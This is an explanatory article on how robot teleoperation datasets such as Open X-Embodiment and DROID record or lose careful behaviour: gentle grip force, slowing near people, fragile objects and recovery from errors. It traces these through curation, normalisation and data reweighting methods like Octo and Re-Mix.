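# Safety conventions in robot teleoperation datasets: gentle force, people, fragile objects and recovery

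## What a teleoperation dataset records, and how to tell whether a safety convention is in it

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot in real time, using a handheld controller, a second arm that the person moves by hand, or a similar device. Robotics laboratories record these sessions and use them to train policies, which are learned programs that turn what a robot senses into its next actions. One prominent kind, the vision-language-action model, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Policies trained this way learn much of how they move from the people in the recordings. A policy has a chance to learn to hold eggs loosely, or to slow down when someone reaches across the table, if the operators did so and the equipment recorded it. Otherwise, the policy has to get that behavior from another source.

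Much of the public evidence comes from three families of recordings. Open X-Embodiment pools robot data from many institutions and contains more than two million recorded attempts, according to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026). DROID is a single project in which 50 people recorded 76,000 successful attempts on one standard robot setup in 52 buildings. The ALOHA family uses two-armed robots. The operator moves a pair of leader arms by hand, and a pair of follower arms copies the motion.

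### From the operator's hand to a training example

The unit in all of these datasets is the episode, one recorded attempt at a task from start to stop (many papers call it a "trajectory" or "demonstration"). *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how its operators record an episode. The operator first types in, or picks from a list, every task that the scene in front of the robot allows. The laptop then chooses one at random, such as putting an apple in a pot. The operator performs the task by moving a handheld virtual-reality controller. Software converts its position and orientation into a target for the arm, and a low-level controller drives the motors towards that target. The operator can also close the gripper gradually.

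In position control, the operator commands where the arm or gripper should go rather than how much force it applies. The force results from the motor controller and the contact. The robot hand in *DexRemo* (2026), a set of tasks in which a hand removes attached objects, also uses position control. Each of its joints tracks the angle of the matching joint on the device the operator moves.

DROID's software stores the images from three stereo cameras, the command, and the robot's proprioception (readings of its own joint positions, velocities and gripper opening) fifteen times a second. When the episode ends, the operator adds a success label that records whether the robot achieved the task. Crowd workers later write up to three instructions that fit the episode.

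A policy receives less than this. For each time step of the version meant for training, DROID's *Exploring the Dataset* page lists three small images, the instructions, 14 numbers for the state of the arm and gripper, and a default action of seven numbers, six for the arm's velocity and one for the gripper's position. That version also includes a fuller set of commands. In April 2026, NVIDIA made another conversion from the raw logs, with fewer episodes than the original release. Its successful episodes average about 324 time steps, or 22 seconds, by the counts in Hugging Face's *DROID* dataset card. The videos have no sound, so the data omits what the operator heard, along with anything they felt through the table or knew about the apple.

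### What behaviour cloning can copy

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the action that the operator took in each recorded situation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, treats it as a supervised learning problem, with no explicit model of what the operator was trying to achieve. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, write the objective in a form that, with observations in place of their states, reads

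$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $o$ is what the record holds at one moment (images, proprioception, instruction), $a$ is the recorded action, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns to that action. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the operator's actions as probable as possible. The formula has no separate term for force, damage or nearby people, so they affect training only if they show up in $o$ or $a$.

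For a policy to copy a careful act, the dataset must record a cue in the observations and a response in the actions. The recording can easily leave out the cue. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that in manipulation the human expert often has much richer sensory information than the robot learner. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns, while the dataset contains only silent video.

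Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved what the best possible imitator does in that position. For each observation it learns the average of the teacher's behaviour over all the situations that produce the same observation. Their illustration has four doors. One opens with a code and pays 1. Of the other three, one pays 2 and two cost 2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the door that pays 2. A student who lacks that knowledge learns to pick among the three unlocked doors at random, for an average loss of two thirds of a point, and never tries the coded door, because the teacher never used it. The teacher made no mistake, and the copy is still worse than playing safe. (The proof assumes a policy flexible enough to represent any function of its observations. A real network may do worse, and a longer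 memory of earlier observations may help it do better.)

Contact with objects causes the same problem. *Design and Experimental Validation of Sensorless 4-Channel Bilateral Teleoperation for Low-Cost Manipulators* (2025) describes a robot learning to spin a loose nut by rubbing it with a finger. Images taken just before and during contact looked almost the same. The policy without force readings in its inputs or outputs failed, often stopping where the gripper only appeared to overlap the nut, while policies with force among their inputs succeeded.

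Rarity is a separate problem that arises even when the dataset records both the cue and the response. Behaviour cloning weights every recorded moment equally, so a behaviour that makes up one per cent of the moments gets one per cent of the weight. Parekh and colleagues show that the resulting policy favours common behaviours. Their example is a dataset in which the robot mostly heads for a goal and steers around an obstacle in only a few moments.

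### Four questions

A safety convention is a careful way of acting that operators follow consistently when the situation calls for it. Loosening the grip for an egg is one. Gripping everything loosely isn't, since nothing about it depends on the egg. Finding a convention in a dataset comes down to four questions:

1. Did the situation that calls for the behaviour arise?
2. Did operators respond to it consistently?
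3. Do the recorded signals show the response?
4. Does the response survive curation and conversion?

Curation means selecting, weighting, trimming or discarding recorded data before training. Conversion means rewriting the data in another format, often with fewer signals. A "no" to any of the four questions can keep the policy from learning the convention. But if the problem is in the signals or the curation, we still don't know how the operators behaved.

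### An egg and a tin

An operator may grip a raw egg softly and a full tin of beans firmly, but the only information about the grip in the dataset may be camera images and the gripper's opening.

A dataset can show how an operator handles a raw egg only if somebody put one on the table. DROID's operators chose their own scenes and tasks, and an operator who has to reset a scene many times has good reason to prefer a plastic egg. Ye and colleagues find that robot datasets still concentrate on short tasks with little contact, such as picking up an object and putting it down. Collection rules can also exclude people from the recordings. Khazatsky and colleagues list "teleoperator in camera view" among the common mistakes that their protocol should prevent. In human-absent data, where no person other than the unseen operator shares the robot's workspace, even a considerate operator cannot demonstrate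 yielding to someone.

One soft grip doesn't make a dataset consistent. If some operators squeeze eggs and others don't, and nothing visible to a camera explains the difference, behaviour cloning learns a mixture of both. Operators also can't always grip as gently as they would like. The two-armed system in *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of contact-heavy tasks, gives its operator no force or touch feedback, so the operator has to judge by eye how hard the gripper presses. This example assumes that every operator watches the shell and stops closing the gripper in time.

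In this example, the recorded signals don't show whether the operator gripped the egg more gently than the tin. Eggshell and tin are both stiff, so the fingers stop at the surface and the measured opening is simply the width of the object, perhaps 45 millimetres for the egg and 75 for the tin. An operator could squeeze the egg twice as hard and the reading would hardly change until the shell broke. The images show that the object is an egg, but a firm grip on it looks the same as a gentle one. The dataset therefore records the cue for a gentle grip but not whether the operator responded to it.

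A policy trained on this log learns gripper widths. Told to pick up the egg, it closes the gripper to 45 millimetres, and the force depends on how somebody tuned the motor controller. The grip could even be too weak to lift the egg, because a position-controlled gripper holds a stiff object firmly when it is commanded to close further than the object allows. A dataset that stores the commanded width as well as the actual one therefore keeps an indirect trace of force. Some datasets record less. TensorFlow's catalogue entry for *berkeley_rpt_converted_externally_to_rlds*, which covers 908 episodes of tabletop pick-and-place, describes the gripper action as binary, so the commands cannot specify a gentler or firmer grip.

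Even if the gripper has a force sensor and the log records the soft grip, a later conversion of the dataset can drop that channel. DROID's training version, for example, has no torque field, while NVIDIA's conversion from the raw logs includes computed and measured torques for the arm's seven joints. A researcher who knew only the training version could easily conclude that DROID never logged torque. Neither version has a force reading for the gripper, so the recovered torques don't directly show how softly it gripped an egg.

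Selecting episodes by success label affects the dataset differently, because the label may mean only that the egg reached the bowl. Ye and colleagues warn that an evaluation that reports only success can hide slipping or over-compression, and a success label would miss a hairline crack in the same way. *DexRemo* is stricter and keeps only successful demonstrations without visible damage or unsafe contact. This filter favours gentle episodes, but it also discards whatever an operator did after damaging something, including any recovery (actions that bring a task back on course after a slip, a missed grasp or another error).

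An experiment in *GIFT* (Sarusi, 2026) is similar to the egg example but uses a plastic cup. A person picked up and held the cup while wearing a glove that measured fingertip force, so the recordings are of a human hand rather than teleoperation. Sarusi then trained two policies for a robot hand on the same recordings, one with the force readings and one with those readings set to zero. Both held the cup intact in all 25 of their trials. The median grip was 1.20 newtons with force readings and 2.55 newtons without.

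Both policies output only finger positions, and the training objective did not include force. The force readings affected which of the demonstrated positions the policy reproduced, and the policy without them had no sign that its grip was already sufficient. Both policies would receive the same success label. The evidence comes from a single-author preprint that tested one cup in one spot. The robot-side forces were estimated from motor current, so their absolute values are approximate, but the comparison between the policies is more reliable because the same estimator measured both.

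### Missing care and mere slowness

A dataset may contain no soft grips even if its operators were careful. Any eggs the robot handled may have been plastic, the log may have had no field for the grip, or a converter may have removed the column that held it. The lack of soft grips starts to suggest carelessness only if fragile objects were present and the recorded signals could have shown a gentle response. Even then, the operators may have had no way to feel how hard the robot was gripping.

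A low average speed is not good evidence of caution, because teleoperation is slow for reasons unrelated to care. Ye and colleagues note that handheld controllers can introduce delay, make scale ambiguous and reduce precision. In *ACE-F* (2025), which tests a teleoperation device with and without force feedback, users lifted simulated objects slightly faster with feedback, probably because they could feel the gripper meet the table and knew when to close it. Without feedback, they probably spent some of the extra time groping for the table. A policy that copies uniformly slow operators will also be slow, which may well soften a collision, but it will not have learned when to slow down.

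Testing for a convention means comparing situations that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the thing that calls for care. One example is arm speed in the same task with and without a colleague's hand within reach, ideally within a single episode. An egg and a full tin make a poor comparison because the tin weighs several times as much and needs a firmer grip just to stay up, so an operator who took no special care with eggs would still hold them more softly. A golf ball is a better comparison because it is nearly as wide as an egg, not much lighter, and very hard to break. If most operators hold golf balls harder than eggs most of the time, they probably have a convention about eggs. A dataset that records only gripper opening can't show this difference, because the reading would be about 45 millimetres for both objects however hard the operators gripped them.

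## Open X-Embodiment: what survives when many datasets are pooled

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) describes how 21 institutions pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories and converted them to one file format. The recordings cover 22 kinds of robot, including single arms, two-armed robots and four-legged ones. The collaboration wanted to know whether a policy trained on many robots would do better on each of them than a policy trained on that robot alone. Each laboratory had recorded its data for its own experiments, with its own equipment and its own idea of a good demonstration. The collection can contain a safety convention only if one of these laboratories recorded it, and later users may still remove it when they process the data.

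Published totals differ mostly because the collection has grown. O'Neill and colleagues give "1M+" episodes, and *Learning Action Priors for Cross-embodiment Robot Manipulation* (2026) still uses that figure. The 60 original datasets add up to about 1.4 million. DROID later added 92,233 episodes, including unsuccessful ones, bringing the sum to the 1.5 million reported in *Octo* (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, 2024). The current total is 2,419,193. Some of the newer additions come from simulators, and the Open X-Embodiment enrollment form invites simulated data as well as real recordings. The increase therefore doesn't represent a million more episodes of people steering real robots.

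### Who or what moved the robots

Two of the 60 original datasets hold nearly three quarters of the episodes. In QT-Opt, with about 580,000 episodes, a learned policy controls Kuka robot arms as they pick objects out of a bin. In Language Table, with about 442,000, a person steers an arm that pushes blocks around a table with a stick. Neither can show an operator gripping an object gently, because QT-Opt had no operator and Language Table had no gripper. Across all 60 datasets, scripts or learned policies moved the robot in slightly more than half of the episodes, and even gentle motion in those episodes isn't evidence of how people behave when they steer.

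The remaining episodes mostly involve moving household objects. O'Neill and colleagues used a language model to extract skills and objects from the written instructions. Most of the skills were forms of picking up and placing, with a long tail that included wiping and assembling, and the objects included appliances, food and utensils. An instruction to pick up an egg doesn't show whether the egg was plastic. In Bridge, a dataset recorded with a small arm called the WidowX, more than two thirds of the data come from scenes labelled as toy kitchens or toy sinks, by the figures in *Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024). Some of the objects may therefore have been toys, which give an operator little reason to be gentle.

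People appear in the collection's SACSoN dataset, where a small wheeled robot drives among pedestrians in offices and school buildings for about 3,000 episodes. A learned policy drives the robot, which has no arm. The recordings may contain useful examples of keeping out of people's way, but they can't show how an operator moves a gripper when somebody reaches across the table.

### From stored episodes to seven numbers

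The shared file format loses little by itself. It can hold different numbers of cameras, depth images and several kinds of action. One of the Stanford datasets, 3,000 episodes of a robot fitting pegs into holes with about two millimetres of clearance, includes force readings. (Again a learned policy controlled the arm, so the readings show how hard the policy pushed.)

Preparing the data for a particular policy removes much more. O'Neill and colleagues trained two policies, RT-1-X and RT-2-X. RT-1-X is a network designed for robots, with 35 million parameters, and RT-2-X is a vision-language-action model with up to 55 billion. Both take camera images and a written instruction, and output seven numbers for the arm and gripper: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper's opening, or the rates at which these change. An eighth output ends the episode. According to the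 instructions DeepMind (2023) published with RT-1-X, that model takes the colour image from one camera overlooking the workspace, and no depth or wrist-camera images.

So neither policy used force as an input or output, and neither received proprioception. Force readings in the source datasets therefore could not affect what they learned. The policies also didn't receive images from the wrist camera, which in many setups has the closest view of the fingers meeting an object.

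O'Neill and colleagues also round each output to one of 256 levels. This loses little precision, since a level would be about a third of a millimetre wide on a gripper that opens 85 millimetres. In their experiments, Hejna and colleagues reduce every gripper command to open or closed, so the commands no longer distinguish a gentle grip from a firm one.

Newer projects keep more of what each laboratory recorded. *REKI* (2026) trains on twelve of the collection's datasets and has a separate input layer for each arrangement of proprioceptive readings, such as joint angles and gripper opening, so the policy receives them in their original form. Force readings are still missing where a laboratory had no force sensor.

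### One centimetre at 3 hertz and at 15

Speed is easier to lose than force, because it can vanish even when every position is correct. Many datasets store an action as a small step, such as "move one centimetre forward". The speed then depends on how many steps the robot takes each second:

$$v = f\,\Delta x$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the step length and $f$ is the control rate in hertz, or steps per second. With one-centimetre steps, an arm moves at 3 centimetres per second at 3 hertz and 15 centimetres per second at 15 hertz. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so for the same moving mass, the faster arm hits with 25 times the energy in a collision.

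Both rates are real. The dataset behind RT-1, in which Google's mobile robots handle objects in office kitchens, runs at 3 hertz, and Taco Play, a set of tabletop recordings from Freiburg, runs at 15. Bridge runs at 5 hertz, QT-Opt and Language Table at 10, and TOTO, which consists of scooping and pouring, at 30. O'Neill and colleagues trained on all six. They left each source's coordinate frame as it was, and let the action numbers stand for absolute positions, relative positions or velocities, depending on the source. They warn that the same action vector can produce very different motions on different robots. (If the number is already a velocity, the control rate doesn't create this ambiguity.)

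A policy may be able to work around this because the robots look different, so it can learn from the images which laboratory it is in and what a step means there. RT-1-X also sees the last 15 images. But if those are consecutive steps, they span nearly five seconds at 3 hertz and just under one second at 15 hertz, and the policy's inputs don't include timestamps. A researcher comparing the caution of two laboratories similarly needs their control rates to interpret the numbers.

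Normalisation, which rescales actions so that different datasets use a similar numerical range, removes another part of the difference. O'Neill and colleagues normalise each dataset separately. Hejna and colleagues do the same and use the standard formula

$$z = \frac{a-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $a$ is the original action, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that action in dataset $k$. Suppose the steps in one laboratory have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre and those in a slower laboratory 0.5, both with a mean of zero. After normalisation, a 1-centimetre step in the first and a half-centimetre step in the second both become 1. The slower laboratory's general pace has gone from the numbers, although anyone who kept $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ can reverse the calculation and get it back.

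Pooling preserves a slowdown within a dataset. If operators in the slower laboratory halve their step near a wine glass, the scaled action drops from 1 to 0.5. *REKI* scales each action by the 1st and 99th percentiles of its own dataset, with the stated aim of removing differences in scale while preserving relative motion within each source. For safety conventions, relative motion is more useful to keep than differences in scale.

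*Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space* (2025) describes a pipeline that converts positions to metres and angles to radians, then resamples the recordings to a standard control rate, so that a centimetre per step means the same speed in every source. Resampling cannot recover a quick correction that happened between two samples, which at 3 hertz are a third of a second apart.

### Whether one laboratory's habits reach another robot

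If a few laboratories recorded careful operators, pooling their data might let a policy carry those habits over to robots whose own data lack them. O'Neill and colleagues found that skills can transfer this way. They tested Google's robot on tasks whose objects and skills appear in the Bridge dataset but not in the robot's own data. RT-2, trained without the pooled data, succeeded in 27.3% of trials, while RT-2-X, trained with it, succeeded in 75.8%. When they removed Bridge from the training data, RT-2-X's rate fell to 42.8%.

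These tests scored whether the robot completed the task. A manner of moving may transfer less well than a skill, because the same action value produces different speeds on robots with different action scales. Network size also matters. The small RT-1-X did worse on the large RT-1 dataset than a network of the same design trained on that dataset alone (73% against 92%). O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, meaning that the small network could not absorb everything in the mixture. Such a network seems likely to lose rare gentle movements.

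### How Octo's developers chose their data

Few projects train on the whole collection, so what survives pooling depends largely on which datasets a project selects. Ghosh and colleagues trained Octo, an open-source policy for many robots, on 25 datasets with about 800,000 episodes. They excluded datasets that had no images or only low-resolution ones, didn't control the gripper through relative movements, were too repetitive, or covered "excessively niche tasks". They then roughly sorted the remaining datasets into more and less diverse groups, doubled the weight of the more diverse group, and reduced the weight of a few datasets with many repetitive episodes.

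None of these rules refers to careful behaviour, but they could affect it in either direction. A wider range of scenes is more likely to include something breakable. The rules could also exclude delicate work, such as fitting pegs into holes, as too niche, or remove repetition that helps reveal conventions. Forty recordings of the same cup on the same table can show whether operators consistently slow down before touching it, which can't be learned from one recording each of forty different objects.

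Ghosh and colleagues call for a more thorough analysis of data mixtures. They designed Octo so that users can add new kinds of input when they fine-tune it (train it further on their own robot) with around 100 demonstrations. A laboratory with a force sensor could add force readings at that stage, but its own operators would have to demonstrate the careful behaviour, because Octo's earlier training included no force readings to link with such behaviour.

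### How Re-Mix learns the weights

Hejna and colleagues wanted to replace this kind of judgement with a calculation. Their method, Re-Mix, gives each "domain", which can be a whole dataset or a scene within one, a weight that sets how often training samples from it.

Re-Mix begins by normalising each domain's actions and sorting them into bins. It then trains a reference policy on the domains in proportion to their size, and stops before that policy overfits any of them. Next it trains a second policy while adjusting the weights, according to

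$$\min_\theta \max_{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\left[\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\big(-\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\big)\right]$$

The expression in square brackets is the excess loss, which measures how much worse the new policy $\pi_\theta$ predicts the actions in domain $D_i$ than the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ does. Here $s$ is the recorded situation, $a$ is the action, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. Training adjusts the policy to reduce the total and shifts the weights towards domains where the excess loss is still large. If the new policy has a loss of 2.0 on one domain and the reference has 1.9, the excess loss is only 0.1, so the policy has little room to improve and the weight falls. If the losses are 1.2 and 0.7, the excess loss is 0.5 and the weight rises. Re-Mix then averages the weights over training, and Hejna and colleagues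 use the averages to train a separate policy for the robot.

They applied this to the RT-X mixture, about 350,000 episodes from the datasets used to train RT-1-X and RT-2-X that have a suitable camera. The weights for some of the sources were as follows.

| Source | Share by size | Weight chosen by experts | Re-Mix weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RT-1 | 40.9% | 26.8% | 42.5% |
| QT-Opt | 24.9% | 25.1% | 12.1% |
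| Bridge | 22.7% | 27.5% | 19.9% |
| TOTO | 3.42% | 4.13% | 16.3% |
| Berkeley UR5 | 1.01% | 1.22% | 2.37% |
| Cable Routing | 0.43% | 1.56% | 0.20% |

On six tasks with ten trials each, the policy trained with the Re-Mix weights succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 48% for the experts' weights and 42% for weights by size. The gains of 32% and 38% in the paper's abstract are therefore percentage points. Hejna and colleagues then cut the data to a quarter and repeated four of the tasks. The success rate fell only from 82.5% to 80% with the Re-Mix weights, but from 52.5% to 32.5% with the experts' weights. With ten trials per task, chance could strongly affect the result on any single task, but the average differences are large.

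Re-Mix measures how well a policy predicts actions, and the robot tests measure success, but neither has a criterion for safety. The only filter on individual outcomes in the RT-X mixture is a success flag that Hejna and colleagues use to select QT-Opt episodes. The large increase for TOTO has no known connection to careful pouring. Hejna and colleagues suspect that TOTO's unusual distribution of actions caused it, and they say this effect isn't necessarily desirable.

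Re-Mix could still affect careful behaviour indirectly. If operators hold some cups loosely because they can feel them bending, but the dataset records only pictures, the changes in grip look random. Neither policy can predict them, so the excess loss stays small and the domain gets no extra weight. If the cue is visible but takes a while to learn, the domain's weight may rise. Re-Mix therefore tends to favour careful behaviour that a policy could copy anyway. It also weights whole domains, so a few gentle grips in a large dataset barely affect that dataset's weight.

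Small domains can almost disappear when a dataset is reweighted. When Hejna and colleagues ran Re-Mix on Bridge, a scene called "toysink5" went from 0.4% of the data to less than 0.003%, and a dishwasher scene in a real kitchen fell from 0.2% to about 0.05%. Nobody has shown that the operators were especially careful in either scene, but if they were, a policy trained with these weights would rarely be trained on examples of that care.

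In a simulation experiment, Hejna and colleagues took 300 demonstrations of fitting a square nut onto a peg and divided them by operator, with two operators labelled "better", two "okay" and two "worse". Re-Mix raised the combined weight of the better pair from 23.2% to 42.8%. With half of the data, the resulting policy succeeded in 77 of 100 trials, compared with 53 when the data was weighted by size. Weighting by size had favoured slower operators because longer demonstrations contain more time steps. However, the labels describe skill at the task, and no one compared how hard the operators pressed.

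### Counting people, fragile objects and force

No one appears to have published a count of people, fragile objects or contact forces across Open X-Embodiment. The metadata wouldn't provide one, because they have no field for a person within reach, a breakable object or a force sensor. They list each dataset's robot, gripper, cameras, control rate, type of scene and method of collection. The organisers' enrollment form gives examples of the metadata's intended uses, such as finding every episode from one model of arm or all the data with wrist cameras.

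Searching the written instructions for words such as "egg", "glass" and "carefully" would be a quick first pass, but it would miss a great deal. QT-Opt, for example, has no instructions. The search could also return false matches, since "glass" might refer to a plastic tumbler, so somebody would have to watch a sample of the videos too.

The sample should cover each dataset separately, because a random draw from the original collection would be mostly bin picking and block pushing. For each episode, viewers would record who or what controlled the robot, whether another person was within the arm's reach, and whether any object looked breakable. A second table would show whether each dataset stores force, motor current, and continuous or two-state gripper commands, and at what control rate. Using the original units and rates, researchers could calculate actual speeds and compare them, within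 each dataset, over the last few centimetres of the approach to fragile and sturdy objects of similar size. They could compare contact force only in datasets with a suitable sensor. They could then repeat the count on the training mixtures for Octo and Re-Mix, weighting each episode as in training, to see how much remains.

The sample would need to be fairly large. If viewers watch $n$ randomly chosen episodes and see no person, they can be 95% confident that people appear in less than roughly $3/n$ of all episodes. For 3,000 episodes, that limit is 0.1%, so a collection of 2.4 million could still include up to about 2,400 episodes with somebody in the robot's workspace.

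## DROID: what its collection rules and recorded signals include and leave out

DROID gave all its operators the same equipment to avoid a problem with pooled collections, where the same number can mean different motions on different robots. Over 12 months, 50 operators at 13 institutions in North America, Asia and Europe used 18 copies of one setup, all running at 15 hertz. Each has a seven-jointed Franka Panda arm with a two-fingered gripper, on a wheeled desk that operators could push from room to room. The 76,000 successful episodes total about 350 hours and cover 564 scenes. A scene counts as new only if the robot's surroundings change substantially, for example when it moves from the sink to the stove.

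DROID's scenes include home kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and offices, where there are other people and fragile objects such as wine glasses. This makes DROID a good candidate for a large dataset that recorded careful behaviour without setting out to.

### A recording session

The operator starts a session by moving the robot to a new scene, preferably a cluttered one with many objects and several possible tasks. The operator positions two cameras around the workspace, calibrates them with a checkerboard, and enters the task list. The software picks tasks from that list at random, which keeps operators from drifting towards easy tasks or nearby objects. From time to time it also prompts the operator to change the scene, for example by nudging the desk, moving a camera, changing the lighting, or adding or removing an object. After up to 100 episodes, or about 20 minutes of recorded motion,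 the operator moves on to another scene.

The operator writes the list of tasks, so the random choice can bring in a fragile object, such as a wine glass, only if the operator was willing to include one. According to DROID's *Collecting Data*, a guide for operators, they can also press a button to draw a different task. The software has a practice mode that saves nothing. If an operator uses it to find out how tightly to hold something unfamiliar, the clumsy first attempts are left out of the dataset.

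The companion guide, DROID's *Teleoperating the Robot*, explains the controls. A trigger on the front of the handheld controller closes the gripper, and the arm responds only while the operator holds down a second trigger on the side. Neither guide gives any instructions about force, speed near people, or fragile objects. The closest is a tip to end each episode with nothing in the gripper, because the robot will drop whatever it is holding when it resets.

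Operators may have been careful even without a shared rule. The data collectors were among the paper's authors, and researchers working in borrowed kitchens had reason not to break things. But any such care depended on each person's habits, which were unlikely to be the same across 50 people. DROID stores an identifier for the data collector with each episode, and each person recorded about 1,500 successful episodes on average. A researcher could therefore check for differences in care by comparing how the same operator handles a glass and a can.

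### People in the scene

DROID was recorded in places such as homes and offices, but its protocol tries to keep the operator out of camera view, and none of the scene changes listed by Khazatsky and colleagues adds a person. The rule covers only the operator, so a housemate could walk past in the background or reach for a cup without breaking it. DROID's maintainers evidently expected some faces, because they blurred faces before releasing the raw recordings. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026), whose *HABIT* dataset has a person in every episode, describe earlier manipulation datasets as usually having no people in them. That is probably true of DROID too, but it is a general description rather than a count.

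Nobody appears to have published a count of how often people enter the picture in DROID's videos. Khazatsky and colleagues analysed the dataset's variety using the instructions and one random frame per episode, which is enough to recognise a kitchen but would miss most interruptions. A hand visible for one second of a 22-second episode has less than a 5% chance of being in that frame. A proper count would require searching whole videos and separating passers-by in the background from people within the arm's reach.

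If an operator slows the arm for a colleague standing just outside the view of all three cameras, the dataset records the slowdown but not the person who prompted it, so the example could be useless for training.

### Breakable objects and their labels

To study what the robot did, Khazatsky and colleagues used a parser to extract the verbs and objects from the written instructions, then used GPT-4 to merge synonymous verbs and remove typos. DROID's 86 "tasks" are the distinct verbs that remained, so placing an egg and placing a sponge count as the same task.

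The extracted objects cover a wide range of everyday categories. The verb charts use a logarithmic scale because the difference between 0 and 10 appearances matters more for variety than the difference between 1,000 and 2,000. Researchers looking for a safety convention would need the actual counts, because establishing one takes many episodes from several operators.

Counting words such as "egg", "glass", "mug" and "plate" in DROID's instructions would give a first estimate of how often breakable objects appear. The instructions are fairly complete. *MolmoAct2* (2026), which describes a family of robot policies, reports that an extended set provides three instructions for 95% of the successful episodes. As in Open X-Embodiment, some matches would be false, and the search would also miss some objects, because an instruction tends to name the object that the robot should move and leave out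 those it has to avoid, such as a vase.

The labels contain even less information about handling. "Put the glass in the sink" fits an episode whether the operator lowers the glass until it touches the metal or lets go five centimetres above it. A crowd worker who wrote "carefully" would be judging from the video, without being able to feel the grip. Researchers have to use the recorded motion to learn how operators treated the glass.

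### What the signals show about speed and force

Speed is the easiest part to see in the data. The paper's appendix lists joint velocities and hand velocity among the recorded signals. The training version omits these velocities but keeps the hand's position at each time step, so researchers can calculate speed from the distance between successive positions. If an operator approaches a glass at 20 centimetres per second and slows to 5, that distance drops from about 13 millimetres to about 3.

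Slowdowns are harder to interpret because people slow down before grasping almost anything. Khazatsky and colleagues already use the point where the gripper first closes to map where the robot touches things. Researchers could use the same point to mark the end of the approach when comparing speeds near fragile and sturdy objects. Pauses are even more ambiguous, because an operator who lets go of the side trigger may be waiting for someone to pass or just moving a tired hand to a better position.

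No one seems to have published such a comparison. The nearest analysis is in *SOLVE* (2026), which studies how far recorded motions can be compressed into a few key positions. Across 57,534 successful DROID episodes, it finds a median of 13 key positions per episode, with 91.3% of the hand's travel on long, nearly straight segments. These figures describe the shape of the path but not its timing, so an arm that approaches a glass slowly would have the same key positions as one that approaches it quickly along the same line.

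For force, the raw release contains more than the paper's appendix suggests. The appendix lists no torques, but the raw logs hold the joint torques that appear in NVIDIA's conversion. These are not contact forces. Franka Robotics' *Robot State*, part of the manufacturer's software documentation, defines the measured joint torques as including friction. It also describes a separate estimate of external torque, which is useful for detecting contact, but NVIDIA's conversion has no column for that estimate. A researcher would have to reconstruct it from the standard equation for a robot arm:

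$$\tau = M(q)\,\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\,\dot q + g(q) + \tau_{\text{friction}} + J(q)^{\top}F$$

Here $\tau$ is the measured torque and $q$ the joint angles. The first two terms are the torque that the arm's motion requires, and $g(q)$ is the torque that holds it up against gravity. The last term comes from the force $F$ that the hand exerts on its surroundings, where $J(q)$ relates joint motion to hand motion. Subtracting the other terms from $\tau$ leaves the torque due to contact.

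This would probably reveal an arm leaning heavily on a table but would be much less reliable for a light touch, because $F$ also includes any errors in the estimates of friction and the arm's mass, as well as the weight of whatever the gripper is holding. Samples 67 milliseconds apart can also miss the peak of a short knock. The raw release is also incomplete. The dataset card for *DROID 1.0.1*, a higher-resolution conversion, lists 95,658 episodes in the training format but only 72,112 with public raw video, so the torques may be unavailable for about a quarter of the episodes.

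The torques at the arm's joints can't show how hard the gripper squeezes, because the two fingers press from opposite sides and their forces cancel. The joints carry the same load whether the gripper holds an egg gently or hard enough to crush it.

DROID's training version stores the gripper's commanded and measured openings. A small gap between them while the fingers are on a glass could be a sign of restraint, but it doesn't establish that the grip was soft, because the force may depend on a separate setting. Facebook Research's documentation for Polymetis, the control software DROID uses, shows a program passing a force value to the gripper when it requests a grasp. If the software always used the same value, a small gap and a large one could correspond to similar forces on a stiff object. The DROID paper's appendix doesn't list this force setting among the recorded signals.

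A soft object such as a paper cup gives way under the gripper's fingers, so the measured opening shows how far the operator squeezed it. Researchers looking for gentle grips in DROID would do better to start with paper cups and bread than with eggs, which barely deform.

### The unsuccessful episodes

Operators marked roughly 16,000 episodes as "not successful", about 17% of all recorded episodes. Khazatsky and colleagues released these episodes but don't count them in the dataset's size. The paper describes no field for the reason, so the same mark could cover a dropped cup, an operator who ran out of patience, or a good grasp that knocked over a plant along the way.

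The failures are also hard to search. In NVIDIA's conversion, 57,639 successful episodes share 53,086 different task entries, while 14,268 failures share only 52. Most failures therefore seem to lack their own instruction, so someone looking for episodes where a glass broke would have to watch the videos.

Some of the failures may contain hardly any motion. For successes, *SOLVE* discards recordings that last under a second or in which the hand barely moves, which removes only 105. It analyzes 13,144 failures, 1,124 fewer than NVIDIA's conversion contains. If the same rule explains the difference, about 8% of the failures were too short or had too little motion to keep. The paths of the remaining failures look much like those of the successes, with 88.9% of the travel on long segments. That would be expected if many attempts went normally until a grasp slipped near the end, but path shape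 alone can't confirm it.

On average a failure lasts about 17 seconds and a success 22, by the frame counts in NVIDIA's conversion. Operators may have tended to stop soon after something went wrong. (False starts pull the average down too.)

Recoveries are probably more common among the successes. An operator who misses an apple, opens the gripper and picks it up on the second try can still put it in the pot and mark the episode as a success. DROID doesn't label recoveries, but researchers could look for candidates by counting gripper closures in tasks that need only one grasp, then checking the videos. Filtering before training could still remove some of these moments. The version of DROID used for *MolmoAct2*, for instance, keeps only successful episodes and cuts significant pauses, which would include a pause to let somebody pass.

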